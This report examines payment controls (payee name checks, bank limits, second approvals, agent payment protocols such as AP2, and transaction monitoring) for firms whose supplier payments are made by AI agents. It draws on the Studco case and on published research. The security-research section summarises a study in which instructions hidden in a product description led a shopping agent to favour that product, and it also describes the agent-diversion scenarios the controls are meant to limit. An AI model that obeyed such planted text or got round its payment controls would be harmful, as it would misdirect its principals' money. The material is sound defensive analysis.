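Both the UK and the EU systems give the result to the payer, on the assumption that the payer will reconsider the payment. If the agent is operating the account, the agent gets the warning, and the control may fail the decision test.

Automating payments could sometimes make the name check more effective. An employee with many payments to finish may click through a warning, while a firm can program its payment software to stop unless the check returns a match. That rule is more reliable in software the agent can't change than in the agent's instructions.

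Problems are more likely when the agent has to resolve the mismatch. The usual advice is to contact the payee, but an agent that does this by replying to the email that supplied the new account number will be asking the fraudster. It should use contact details that the firm held before the change, and preferably leave the call to a person. A close match has a different weakness. The result includes the account holder's actual name, and the usual advice is to correct the name and try again, so the second attempt should match. That's harmless if the original name was a misspelling, but if only the agent saw the first result, nobody else can judge whether it was.

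The sending bank could address much of this by also sending the result of the name check to someone other than the agent. It learns the result before the payment goes out, so it could hold payments to any new payee whose name fails to match until a person named by the firm approves the payee through a separate login. The message should come from the bank and show the name the agent entered. "Unavailable" should count as a failure, because no comparison took place. The bank would also need to keep a record of earlier attempts and stop the agent's login from changing who receives the messages.

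The extra work would be modest for most firms. Suppose that each month a firm makes £2m of payments and adds or changes ten suppliers, three of which fail to match. Someone has to make three phone calls, which seems a reasonable amount of work to protect those payments.

In the EU, such a hold would have to comply with the rule that the check must not prevent the payer from authorising a payment. A hold that the firm requested probably complies, because the payer is the firm, not its agent, and the firm can still authorise the payment through the person it named. A bank that imposed the hold against the firm's wishes would have a weaker case that it was following the rule.

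Sending mismatches to a person would still not catch the invented supplier, because its name matches the account. For the person to catch it, the bank would have to tell them about every new payee, even when the name matches. A short message saying that the firm's account can now pay Northgate Supplies, for example, would give an employee the chance to ask who that company is. The bank already has the information it needs to send this message.

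### Payment by account number in the US

The US has no general requirement like those in the UK and the EU. Some banks and specialist companies sell account validation, an optional service that checks whether an account is open and, in some versions, whether the payee's name matches the account. If a firm's agent decides when to run the validation, the agent can skip it.

In the US, section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the receiving bank pay by account number alone if it does not know that the name and number in a payment instruction identify different people. The bank has no duty to check whether they match. New York has enacted this rule (New York State Senate, *Misdescription of Beneficiary*).

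The section also divides the loss between the firm and its own bank. A firm does not have to pay for its instruction if it proves that the recipient was not entitled to the money. But the firm loses this protection if its bank proves that the firm had notice that other banks might pay by number. A document the firm signed beforehand is enough proof, so a sentence in the account agreement can put the loss back on the firm. Whichever bears the loss can try to recover the money from the recipient, who may well have spent it or passed it on.

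Section 4A-207 can protect a firm only if the payee's name and account number conflict. If the firm's agent entered the real account holder's name, the two match and the firm has no protection under the section, even if it never received notice that the bank might pay by account number alone.

### Studco and the warnings nobody read

Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel, an Ohio company, for over nine years when it received an email in October 2018 with details of a new bank account. The email appeared to come from an account manager at Olympic. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled on the resulting dispute in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Niemeyer.

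The email was fraudulent and not very convincing. It came from an address ending in "Olysteel.net" instead of "Olysteel.com", and the new account was at 1st Advantage, a local credit union in Virginia. Nobody at Studco verified the change with Olympic. Studco sent four ACH payments totalling $558,868.71, using Olympic's name and the account number from the email. The account belonged to a longtime customer of the credit union, who had answered a job advertisement and believed she was handling money for a real estate business. The money went on to the scammers, whom the FBI never identified. Studco then paid Olympic's four invoices again.

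The credit union's software had compared the names and produced a warning about each payment. But it produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings every day, some about differences as small as a missing initial. It didn't alert anyone, and staff didn't routinely read the reports. The credit union's lawyers, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025), add in *Brief in Opposition* that the software generated each warning only after it had accepted the deposit.

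The trial judge found that 1st Advantage would have discovered the mismatch when the first payment arrived if it had had reasonable routines, and ordered the credit union to pay Studco the full amount. The Fourth Circuit reversed on 26 March 2025. Judge Niemeyer held that "know" in section 4A-207 means actual knowledge, and that because a bank has no duty to look for conflicting names, it has no duty to set up routines for finding them. Nobody had read the warnings before the deposits, so the credit union wasn't liable. The code puts the loss on the party that dealt with the thief and supplied the wrong account number, here Studco. The court also rejected the trial judge's second ground, that the credit union had a duty of care over the money as if Studco had left goods in its keeping.

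Judge Wynn agreed with the result but was less sure that nobody at the credit union knew. On 25 October, two attempted transfers abroad from the account had triggered a sanctions alert, and the credit union's compliance manager had begun an investigation that included the account's history. An employee could have seen the earlier warnings then, before the last two payments, worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. But Wynn thought Studco had sued the wrong institution, because it could claim only from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which could then claim from 1st Advantage.

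The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 6 October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). Studco had argued that other appeal courts apply a stricter test. Bredehoft and Pratt replied that the two Eleventh Circuit opinions Studco relied on set no binding precedent, and that the banks won in both. In one of them, the court discussed due diligence but found that an automated system that ignored names easily met the standard.

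The ruling follows the wording of the code closely, but it creates an awkward incentive for banks to leave the warnings they collect unread, since they are safe if they do and reading them may give them the knowledge that makes them liable. Niemeyer argued on practical grounds that staff could not review every trivial discrepancy without badly slowing payments. That is true of the credit union's reports, but British banks handle over 2 million name checks a day differently. They use software to separate close matches from complete mismatches, and they put the question to the payer, who knows whom they meant to pay, before the money moves.

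If an AI agent had handled Studco's invoices and acted on the same email, the credit union would have been in the same legal position. Studco's lawyers would still have had to argue about what the credit union knew, because section 4A-207 applies the same way whether a person or software entered the wrong account number.

### Do name checks reduce misdirected payments and fraud?

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator believes that checking the payee's name reveals diverted payments, and its evidence is strongest for honest mistakes. *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reported fewer accidental misdirected payments as providers introduced the check. This is to be expected, since a person who has mistyped an account number has good reason to correct it.

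The same document reported rising fraud at receiving providers that didn't offer the check. That suggests fraudsters prefer accounts whose names nobody checks. The rise doesn't show how far total fraud fell, because some fraudsters may have just moved their accounts to those providers. They have fewer opportunities to do so within Faster Payments now that coverage is nearly complete.

The regulator's 2026 consultation links to an article in which Form3, a payments technology company, says a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent if the name doesn't match. How useful a warning is also depends on how rare fraud is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 matching payments is fraudulent. Then 25 in 10,000 mismatched payments, or 1 in 400, would be fraudulent. A mismatch would be a good reason to make a phone call but a poor reason to refuse the payment outright, which helps to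 explain why both the UK and the EU leave the decision to the payer.

It would help to know how often each result occurs and how often payers continue after a "no match". The Payment Systems Regulator gives the number of checks but not how many produced each result. The EU regulation requires banks to report each year on their charges and on payments they rejected because of sanctions, but not on the results of name checks. The European Commission's review, due by October 2028, must evaluate the same two subjects, so it may not provide these figures either.

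The UK's main recent study of fraud policy doesn't establish whether checking the payee's name reveals a diverted payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, examines authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the payer into sending the money. It found that the value of such fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But the study was designed to evaluate the duty to reimburse victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures, and it did not evaluate name checks separately.

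It would have been hard to separate the effect of name checks from that of the reimbursement duty with the same data. Frontier Economics explain that the duty affected all firms at once, which left no unaffected group to compare them with. The duty began in October 2024, the same month as the deadline for the last large group of providers to introduce name checks, so a simple comparison of fraud before and after that month would mix the two effects. Frontier Economics found that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, and took this as a sign that the duty was working. Some of those firms may also have been late to adopt name checks, which would produce a similar pattern.

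The earlier stages of the rollout offer a better test, because some banks had the check years before others. A researcher could compare fraud and misdirected payments at each bank before and after it joined, using banks that hadn't yet joined as the comparison group. The regulator chose the 32 providers in the 2023 group for their likely effect on fraud and misdirected payments, so they were not typical of later providers, and the result would need to be interpreted with some care.

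## How much can limits and second approvals held at the bank restrict an agent?

A bank only needs to know the amount of a payment to enforce a limit on it. It doesn't have to judge whether an invoice is genuine or check whose name is on the receiving account. Limits therefore work even when an agent diverts money on its own initiative, which name checks mostly miss. But they only cap the loss, because a diverted payment within the limit still goes through.

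### What a bank can limit

Banks differ in what they offer business customers, but these are the common limits.

| Limit | What the bank refuses | Main weakness against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | Any single payment above a set amount | Smaller payments can add up to the same sum |
| Per day | Any payment that takes the day's total above a set amount | It has to be high enough for the firm's busiest day |
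| Per user | Payments above one login's own allowance | It fails if the agent shares an employee's login |
| Per account | Payments above a limit for that account | The agent may have access to other accounts |
| New payees | Payments above a lower limit to recently added payees | It ignores payees the firm already has |
| Approved-payee list | Any payment to an account that isn't on the list | It fails if the agent can add to the list |

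A per-user limit works best if the agent has its own login. If it uses the finance manager's login, the bank has to apply the same limit to both, and the firm can't block the agent without also blocking the manager.

A firm can set a per-account limit by keeping little money in the account the agent uses. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes pre-funded "AI wallets", from which an agent can spend up to a capped budget without approval for each payment. A firm could do much the same with an ordinary bank account that has no overdraft. If an employee checked the payments each week before topping the account up to £500,000, the agent could divert at most £500,000 between checks. This works only if the agent has no access to the account that the top-ups come from.

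An approved-payee list is the strictest of these limits. It would stop the redirected payment and the one to the invented supplier, as long as the list records account numbers as well as names and the agent can't change it. It would also stop the unwanted purchase if the firm had never bought from that vendor. It wouldn't stop the listed cheque, because a list for electronic payments doesn't cover cheques.

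Payment networks also set maximums, but these hardly restrict an ordinary firm.

| Network | Maximum per payment |
|---|---|
| Faster Payments (UK) | £1m |
| FedNow (US) | $10m |
| RTP (US) | $10m |
| Same Day ACH (US) | $1m, rising to $10m on 17 September 2027 |

The Faster Payments maximum is 200 times the firm's average supplier payment of £5,000. The maximums also apply to each payment separately, so an agent could send a second payment a minute after the first.

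American payment networks are raising their maximum payment sizes. RTP went from $1m to $10m in February 2025 (Digital Transactions, *FedNow Announces a $10 Million Transaction Limit, Set for November*), and FedNow did the same that November (Federal Reserve Financial Services, *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases*, 2025). Nacha's *Same Day ACH Per Payment Limit to Increase to $10 Million* (2026) cites larger invoice and tax payments among the reasons for the next increase. Network operators want to carry large payments, so they are unlikely to set a maximum low enough to restrain one firm's agent.

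Banks can set lower limits than the network's. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service announces new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* describes a feature that lets banks set thresholds for the value and frequency of payments by customer segment. But a threshold for all small businesses has to be high enough for the busiest of them, so a firm that wants to restrict its agent needs limits of its own.

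### How much could the agent divert before anyone noticed?

An agent could divert at most roughly its daily limit multiplied by the number of working days before somebody notices. The firm pays its suppliers about £2m a month, or £91,000 per working day. Some days are busier than others, so it might set a daily limit of £150,000. If someone checks the bank statements only once a month, a diversion could go unnoticed for 22 working days. The limit would allow £3.3m of payments in that time, more than the firm normally pays suppliers in a month.

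The account might not hold that much, and real suppliers would soon complain if the agent stopped paying them. But an agent that kept paying every genuine bill, £2m in total, could still divert £1.3m without exceeding the limit.

Even so, a limit of £150,000 a day would be too low for some firms. Paying out £2m would take 14 working days, and a firm that pays its suppliers that amount in one monthly run would need a £2m limit on the day of the run. It could ask the bank to allow the higher limit only on that day.

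A separate limit on payments to new payees restricts the agent much more. If the agent can send new payees a total of £10,000 a day, they can receive at most £220,000 in 22 days.

| Somebody notices after | Most the agent can send in total (£150,000 a day) | Most it can send to new payees (£10,000 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | £150,000 | £10,000 |
| 5 working days | £750,000 | £50,000 |
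| 10 working days | £1.5m | £100,000 |
| 22 working days | £3.3m | £220,000 |

Noticing a diversion after one day instead of 22 reduces both figures by 95%. To get the same reduction by lowering the daily limit, the firm would have to set it at about £6,800, which is too low for it to pay its bills. Once the limits are reasonably close to what the firm needs, discovering a diversion sooner helps more than lowering the limits further.

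The £150,000 daily limit would not stop the £40,000 diversion. The new-payee limit would stop it if the agent tried to send the whole sum to an unfamiliar account, as in the redirected payment and the invented supplier. Diverting the money in instalments of £10,000 would take four days, and a person who checked the payments daily would have a chance to spot the first instalment.

The bank also has to decide when a payee stops being new. If a payee lost that status automatically after ten working days, the agent could send it £100,000 in those ten days and up to £1.8m in the remaining twelve. A safer rule is to treat a payee as new until a person at the firm has confirmed the payee.

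Neither a new-payee limit nor an approved-payee list restricts payments to known suppliers. The agent could overpay the packaging company, or order unwanted computing from a vendor the firm already uses. The firm has a better chance of getting an overpayment back from a company it knows, and could deduct it from the next bill. The price of computing already delivered would be harder to recover.

### Limits on cards

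A company card can have limits per purchase and per month, and the issuer can also restrict where it can be used. Each merchant has a four-digit category code for its line of business. If the firm blocked the codes for computing services, the issuer would decline the agent's unwanted purchase. This doesn't work if the firm also buys computing legitimately. The code also describes the merchant's business rather than the item bought.

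Single-use card numbers are more precise. The issuer creates a number that works for one purchase, up to a maximum amount and sometimes only at a named merchant. If an employee requests one for each approved purchase, the agent can't spend the money on much else. Each request takes the employee a few minutes, so this suits a firm that makes a few large card purchases better than one that makes hundreds of small ones. If the agent can create the numbers itself, only the card's overall limit restricts it.

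### What makes a second approval independent?

With a second approval, often called dual authorisation, the bank accepts the agent's instruction but holds the payment until another user releases it. This can stop a diverted payment that is within every limit, including one to a known supplier. It works only if the agent can't give or influence the approval.

The second approver has to be a person whose login the agent can't use. An agent that works across a finance team's software may have access to several employees' passwords, and if it can log in as both the person who submits a payment and the person who approves it, the second approval adds no protection. A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a person if it reads the same emails and records, because a false invoice that misled one could mislead the other.

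The approver also needs a separate device, because many banks confirm an approval with a code, and an agent that can read the mailbox or computer where the code arrives can enter it. UK and EU law requires "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a phone. Freshfields points out that these rules assume a human and don't explicitly deal with agents. The UK government has committed to revoking the current authentication regulations so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes, according to the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*. In the meantime, the firm can itself require approval on a phone or card reader that only the approver holds.

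Finally, the approver should read the details from the bank's record, not from the agent's summary. Besides the payee and the amount, the bank can show when the firm added the payee and how much it has paid that account before. If the approver saw that the £40,000 was going to an account added yesterday, with no previous payments, they would have a good reason to phone the packaging company. They would still need to see the invoice somewhere the agent can't edit, or ask the colleague who ordered the boxes.

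Approving payments in bulk weakens the check. In a file of 400 payments, a diverted payment of £40,000 is a single line. The approver would do better with a short list of the new payees, changed account numbers and largest payments.

Requiring a second approval for only some payments also saves time. Checking 400 payments a month at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours. If the firm required a second approval only for payments above £20,000 and payments to new payees, there might be 30 to check, which would take two and a half hours even at five minutes each. The agent could still send payments of up to £20,000 to known suppliers without approval.

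### Who can change the limits?

All these controls depend on entitlements, the bank's record of what each user may do. An agent that pays suppliers needs permission to prepare payments and perhaps to send small ones. It doesn't need permission to add payees, raise limits, create users or change the firm's contact details. As with positive pay, only people should hold administrator rights. The bank should also require two administrators to agree before it loosens any control. The firm should give the bank these restrictions in writing, which can also affect who bears a loss.

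A waiting period gives people time to object to a change. If a higher limit takes effect only after 24 hours and the bank immediately tells two named people, either can cancel the increase before the agent can use it. Changes that tighten a control should take effect immediately. Ashfords recommends an immediate stop function for agents, and an employee who spots a diversion on Friday evening shouldn't have to wait until Monday to use it.

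Banks may also phone the firm before acting on a large payment or a change to the firm's settings, a check known as a call-back. The bank should call a named person on a number that it recorded earlier and that the agent can't change. The firm's main phone line is a poor choice because some firms use AI to answer it.

Alerts don't stop payments, and an alert about an instant transfer arrives after the money has gone, but they help somebody notice sooner. An alert that reaches a person on the same day could reduce the possible loss to new payees from £220,000 to £10,000. It has to go to a phone or mailbox that the agent doesn't manage, which rules out the accounts inbox if the agent collects invoices there. If anyone changes the address for alerts, the bank should notify the old address too. The firm should limit the number of alerts, since an employee who gets one for each of 400 payments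 will probably stop reading them, much as the credit union's staff did in the Studco case.

The rough estimates below show how much time the controls might take for the firm with 400 suppliers, which adds or changes about ten of them a month.

| Measure | Delay to genuine payments | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | None on most days, but the firm may have to spread out large runs | An hour to set up, then an occasional review |
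| New-payee limit or approved-payee list | Up to a day while a person confirms the payee | Ten minutes per payee, under two hours a month |
| Separate account with weekly top-ups | None if the top-up is on time | Half an hour a week |
| Second approval for large payments and new payees | A few hours, or longer if the approver is away | Two and a half hours a month |
| Waiting period for higher limits | A day for each increase | A few minutes per change |
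| Call-back | Until the bank reaches someone, which may mean missing that day's cut-off | Five to ten minutes per call, for both the firm and the bank |
| Alerts | None | A few minutes a day |

Using all of these would take roughly one working day a month, which is modest for a firm that pays out £2m. The delays may be harder to accept, for instance when a new supplier won't ship until it has the money. A deputy approver would prevent many of them.

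### Limits written into the agent's permission to pay

Some newer payment schemes attach limits to the permission the agent uses to pay. How independent these limits are of the agent depends on who checks them when a payment arrives.

With UK variable recurring payments, the customer agrees limits with the company that will start the payments, and authenticates with the bank once, when setting up the permission. The standards maintained by Open Banking, the UK standards body, then require the bank to enforce those limits on every payment without authenticating the customer again. In Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments*, the conditions for this include a fixed payee and clear parameters for the amount, such as a maximum per payment and a maximum total. The payments company Modulr makes both maximums compulsory, according to its *Creating a cVRP Consent*.

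The firm might allow payments to the packaging company of up to £50,000 each and £60,000 a month in total. The agent couldn't use this permission to pay anyone else, and it could overpay the company by at most the difference between £60,000 and the month's real bills. To pay an invented supplier this way, the agent would need a new permission, so the firm would have to ensure that only a person could authenticate with the bank.

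The firm would need a separate permission for each of its 400 suppliers, and few of them could use the system today. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026) reports that a scheme for commercial variable recurring payments launched on 2 June 2026. Its first uses include payments to utilities, financial services companies and government, according to the FCA's *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025). The FCA's *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative* says that the regulator expects the launch to encourage other schemes, and that the government plans to give open banking companies a new right of access for variable recurring payments.

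Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. The user signs a "mandate", a digital permission that states the limits, and the agent presents it when it pays. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a mandate can contain, including a range for the amount, a total budget, a set of allowed payees, a frequency and a range of dates. A budget is harder to check than a maximum per payment, because the checker has to keep a running total of the agent's spending. The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, but its example appears to be in dollars. Software that confused the two would be wrong by a factor of 100.

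AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, which supplies the card or account details for the purchase, to check the limits before releasing those details. The card network, if involved, must check them too. Both must make these checks with conventional software, so nobody can persuade an AI model to waive a limit. The screen on which the user approves the mandate must not depend on an AI model either.

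AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company that supplies the agent, rather than the user's bank, to also act as the credential provider. That company would then be checking its own agent's payments, so the check would be less independent than one by the firm's bank.

AP2 initially covers payment methods such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later. Its list of allowed payees identifies each payee by a reference, a name and sometimes a website. The list will probably have to include account numbers for AP2 to stop redirected bank transfers.

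Visa checks the limits in its own card network. Mark Nelsen, a Visa executive, says in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* that Visa verifies the user's instruction, loads it into the network and compares the agent's purchase with it. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of an instruction to buy a certain pair of shoes for no more than $100. Users can also choose merchant categories and require real-time approval for certain purchases, according to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card safely*. Companies that supply agents must register with Visa, and users need a passkey (a digital key that replaces a password) tied to their own device.

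Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives registered agents a token, which replaces the card number and which the user can restrict. A card network is more independent of the agent than the agent's supplier is. But both schemes focus on consumer shopping, and the check is only as precise as the instruction. If the firm told its agent to buy computing for up to £40,000, the network would have no reason to reject a computing purchase that the firm didn't need.

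### What security researchers found

Researchers published several security studies of AP2 in 2026. Some examined how an agent can end up making the wrong purchase or holding an overly broad permission, and others examined whether the later checks are reliable.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent that followed AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. AP2's signatures remained valid, because they prove only that nobody changed the purchase after approval. The test used a single request, and newer agents may do better than the older model it used, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user also had to approve the purchase and could have noticed the wrong shoes. A firm that lets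 its agent buy without approval would lack that protection.

A user can also approve limits that are too loose. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rates eight of them as high. Its demonstrations use a system the researchers built themselves, because no complete public AP2 system was available. In one scenario, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 but approves a limit of $80 with no restriction on the payee, because misleading information from the merchant makes the looser terms look routine. The scenario is invented, so it doesn't show how often real users would agree. But the approval screen shows the $80 limit, which suggests that accurate figures may not be enough if the explanation beside them comes from the agent or the seller. The paper recommends that the screen reject any maximum above the user's original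 limit.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) argues that once a payment is approved, an agent that retries it or works on several payments at once could use the permission twice or for the wrong purchase. In the paper's tests, extra checks at the time of payment prevented this and caused little delay.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in AP2 version 0.2, based on its sample code, and concludes that the specification leaves limits on payees unenforced. If a mandate lists allowed payees, the published specification does require a check against that list. But it doesn't seem to require a list, and without one the agent may be free to pay anyone. Companies may well fix faults in the sample code before using it for real payments.

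In the broadest of these studies, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues examined AP2 and three similar protocols. They wrote each protocol's rules as a mathematical model and used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of steps that break a stated requirement, such as the rule that one permission should not produce two payments. They assumed that the agent might choose the wrong service, change details or repeat requests, whatever the cause. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings. They found that a payment can differ from what the user authorised even when every party carries out its own step correctly. For each violation they kept, they added the missing check to the model and confirmed that the requirement then held.

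Developers can therefore fix many of these faults, but a firm that uses such a protocol now should also keep ordinary limits at its bank or card issuer. If a faulty check let the agent use a £5,000 permission repeatedly in one day, a daily card limit of £10,000 would stop it after the second payment.

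## Can the bank's monitoring recognise diversion in a properly authenticated payment?

Transaction monitoring can catch a diverted payment that has the right credentials and stays within every limit. The bank's software compares each payment with what the bank knows about the payer, the payee and earlier frauds, and picks out those that look wrong. It may distinguish between two £15,000 supplier payments that a limit would treat alike. Monitoring works best when the money is going to an account that criminals use, and badly when it is going to an honest company.

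### How a bank scores a payment

Suppose the agent tells the bank to pay £40,000. Before releasing the money, the bank's software typically calculates a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the payment goes ahead. If it is above, the bank can show a warning, hold the payment while staff review it, or refuse it.

Part of the score may come from fixed rules, such as an alert for any payment above £25,000 to a payee added the same day. Another part comes from a profile of the customer, which lets the bank compare the payment's size, timing and destination with those of earlier payments. A business's profile can be imprecise. The firm has a few suppliers with bills of £40,000, so a large payment would not stand out by its amount alone, and a smaller diversion would be even harder to spot. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 14,165 payments, worth £75.6m, that fraudsters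 deceived UK businesses into making in 2025. The average was about £5,300, close to the £5,000 that the firm pays an average supplier.

Banks also check which device the customer's instruction comes from, where the device is, and how the user types and moves around the screen. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology, claim that such data can expose anomalies even when the credentials are valid. That is plausible for a thief with a stolen password, who will probably type differently from its owner. Finally, the bank may score the receiving account, using its own records or data from specialist companies.

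These signals were mostly developed for human customers. Some of them lose their value when the usual user is software.

| Signal | What it can reveal about a human payer | When the payer uses an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time and frequency | A payment unlike the customer's earlier ones | Still available, but the agent's own past payments set the standard |
| Device and location | A login from an unfamiliar phone or country | The same server sends honest and diverted payments. A stolen key used elsewhere would still stand out |
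| Typing, mouse movements and pauses | A stranger at the keyboard, or a customer following a fraudster's instructions over the phone | Absent on a direct connection. In a browser, the agent may resemble malware |
| Answers to the bank's questions | A customer who can't explain the payment | The agent may be the one answering |
| Age and activity of the receiving account | A mule account | Unchanged |
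| Links between accounts | A network that passes stolen money along | Unchanged |

Agents weaken session signals, such as how fast a form is filled in, more than any other kind. If payment forms on a person's account are suddenly completed in half a second, the bank has reason to suspect malware. An agent works that fast every day, so the bank must either switch off the alert for the login it uses or accept constant false alarms. If the agent has its own login, the bank can at least build a separate profile for it. Software that always pays from the same server on the same days may even be easier to profile than a person, and a sudden change could mean that somebody has tampered with it. But the agent can also send a diverted payment from the usual server at the usual time, with only the account number changed.

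Payments that start outside the bank's own website already cause a similar problem. One provider told Frontier Economics that it struggled to apply equally robust controls to open banking payments because it could not see some of the key risk indicators. A bank that receives an agent's instructions over a direct connection will probably have just as little information.

The customer profile also does poorly on the information test of independence, because the agent has created much of the history. If the agent has paid an invented supplier every month for six months, a seventh payment looks normal. Signals about the recipient do much better, because they come from another bank's records or from the network.

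### Tracing mule accounts

The receiving bank is usually the first to have evidence that an account is a mule account. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* lists warning signs, including a corporate payment into a consumer's account, an unusually large sum for that account, and a series of similar credits in a short time. These signs are more worrying if the account is new or has long been dormant.

Criminals rarely leave the money in the first mule account. They often pass it to a second at another bank, then a third, so each bank sees only one step. UK providers told Frontier Economics that they now pay more attention to these later accounts and sometimes freeze them. They invested in this monitoring partly because the rules make them share the cost of reimbursing victims. But sharing data between banks remains difficult. One small provider said that when it blocks suspected fraudsters, they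 open accounts elsewhere.

According to UK Finance, banks disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many mules the banks missed, which nobody can count directly. Researchers can avoid this problem by building an artificial payment system in which they know which accounts are criminal.

### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, published by the BIS Innovation Hub in June 2025, tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all the banks, could help them find criminal accounts. The Hub is part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and ran the project with the Bank of England.

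The team trained AI models on anonymised bank data and used them to generate a year of realistic payments, comprising 308 million transactions across 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. It then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were criminal. Each bank had all the data on its own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a coded identifier for each account.

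The team trained the detection models on seven types of scheme from the first nine months and tested them on the last three months. It also tested them on the other three types, which were not in the training data. In each test, the models flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The table shows what share of the criminal accounts they found.

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
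|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Combining the two sources helped only modestly. The gain was greatest for schemes that spread money across many accounts at different banks. The payment system did much worse on schemes that used few accounts or mixed bank transfers with cash.

False alarms were common even in this favourable setting. The models flagged 1% of accounts, and about 1% were criminal, so a bank that found 44% of the criminal accounts was wrong about more than half of those it flagged. Flagging fewer accounts reduced the errors. Only 5% of the 500 accounts that the payment system rated riskiest were innocent, but when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the criminal ones, 73% of those flagged were innocent.

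These results don't directly give a detection rate for diverted payments. The data contained no business accounts or payments between businesses. The task was also to find accounts that launder money, which is easier than judging a single payment before it leaves, because an account builds up a pattern over weeks. And real criminals may not follow the schemes that experts described.

The results for new schemes are the most relevant to AI agents, because a bank is unlikely to have many confirmed examples of agents diverting money. In the Hertha tests, "unsupervised" models, which look for anything unusual without learning from past cases, found only 5% of the accounts in new schemes, and 92–95% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. Models trained on older schemes found 31%. So a bank with no examples of diversion by agents would probably do better to look for known signs of mule accounts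 than for strange behaviour by agents.

### What banks stop in practice

UK banks stopped £1.68bn of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1, according to UK Finance. Most of this was card fraud. Banks also stopped 70% of attempted remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into somebody's account online, by phone or through an app and sends the money out. They blocked £240.2m of it, and criminals took £104.4m from customers' accounts.

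Remote banking fraud resembles diversion by an agent in that the criminal often has genuine passwords. But the criminal is also likely to be using an unfamiliar device, which an agent isn't, and the 70% reflects all the banks' defences, not just monitoring. For both reasons, the figure for agents would very likely be lower. The 70% also excludes authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which is the closer parallel to an agent that a fraudster has tricked.

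Banks recover much less after a payment has left the account. Frontier Economics collected data from 19 providers on APP fraud claims made after October 2024. Receiving banks had sent back some or all of the money in 28% of cases, but only 16% of the total value.

The burden on honest customers is harder to estimate. Frontier Economics could not do so because providers did not supply comparable figures on how many payments they hold or how many of those are legitimate. The BIS Innovation Hub mentions reports that up to 95% of the alerts from many banks' systems are false. Simple arithmetic explains most of this high rate, rather than bad engineering.

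### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 10 are diverted. Its monitoring flags 60% of diverted payments and 0.1% of honest ones. It therefore catches 6 diversions and also flags about 1,000 honest payments, so only about 0.6% of its alerts are for diverted payments.

The system wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand, but only one payment in 100,000 here is diverted, so false alarms outnumber diverted payments by about 100 to 1. Criminal transactions were 40 times more common in the Hertha data, at 1 in 2,500.

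The bank can make each alert more likely to be a real diversion by raising its threshold, though it will then miss more diversions, or by concentrating on riskier payments. In the second row of the table below, a higher threshold reduces the detection rate to 40% and the false alarm rate to 0.01%. In the third, the bank keeps the original threshold but monitors only payments to new payees, which are assumed to make up 5% of all payments and include 8 of the 10 diversions. The figures are illustrative.

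| Approach | Diversions caught each day | False alarms each day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all payments | 6 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Raise the threshold | 4 of 10 | 100 | 4% |
| Monitor only new payees | About 5 of 10 | 50 | 9% |

Concentrating on new payees removes 95% of the false alarms and misses only about one more diversion a day, which is why information about the recipient is so valuable. But in the third row, the bank would never look at a diversion to a vendor the firm already uses.

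Investigating alerts can be worth the money even if few of them lead to a diversion. If each alert takes a member of staff 15 minutes, the 1,006 alerts take about 250 hours a day, which might cost £10,000. Six diversions of £40,000 would come to £240,000, or 24 times the cost of the investigations. But Open Banking (2026) puts the average loss per fraud case on UK open banking payments at £676 in the first quarter of the year. Six losses of that size come to about £4,100, which is less than the cost of finding them. It therefore makes sense for a bank to investigate large payments at lower risk scores than small ones.

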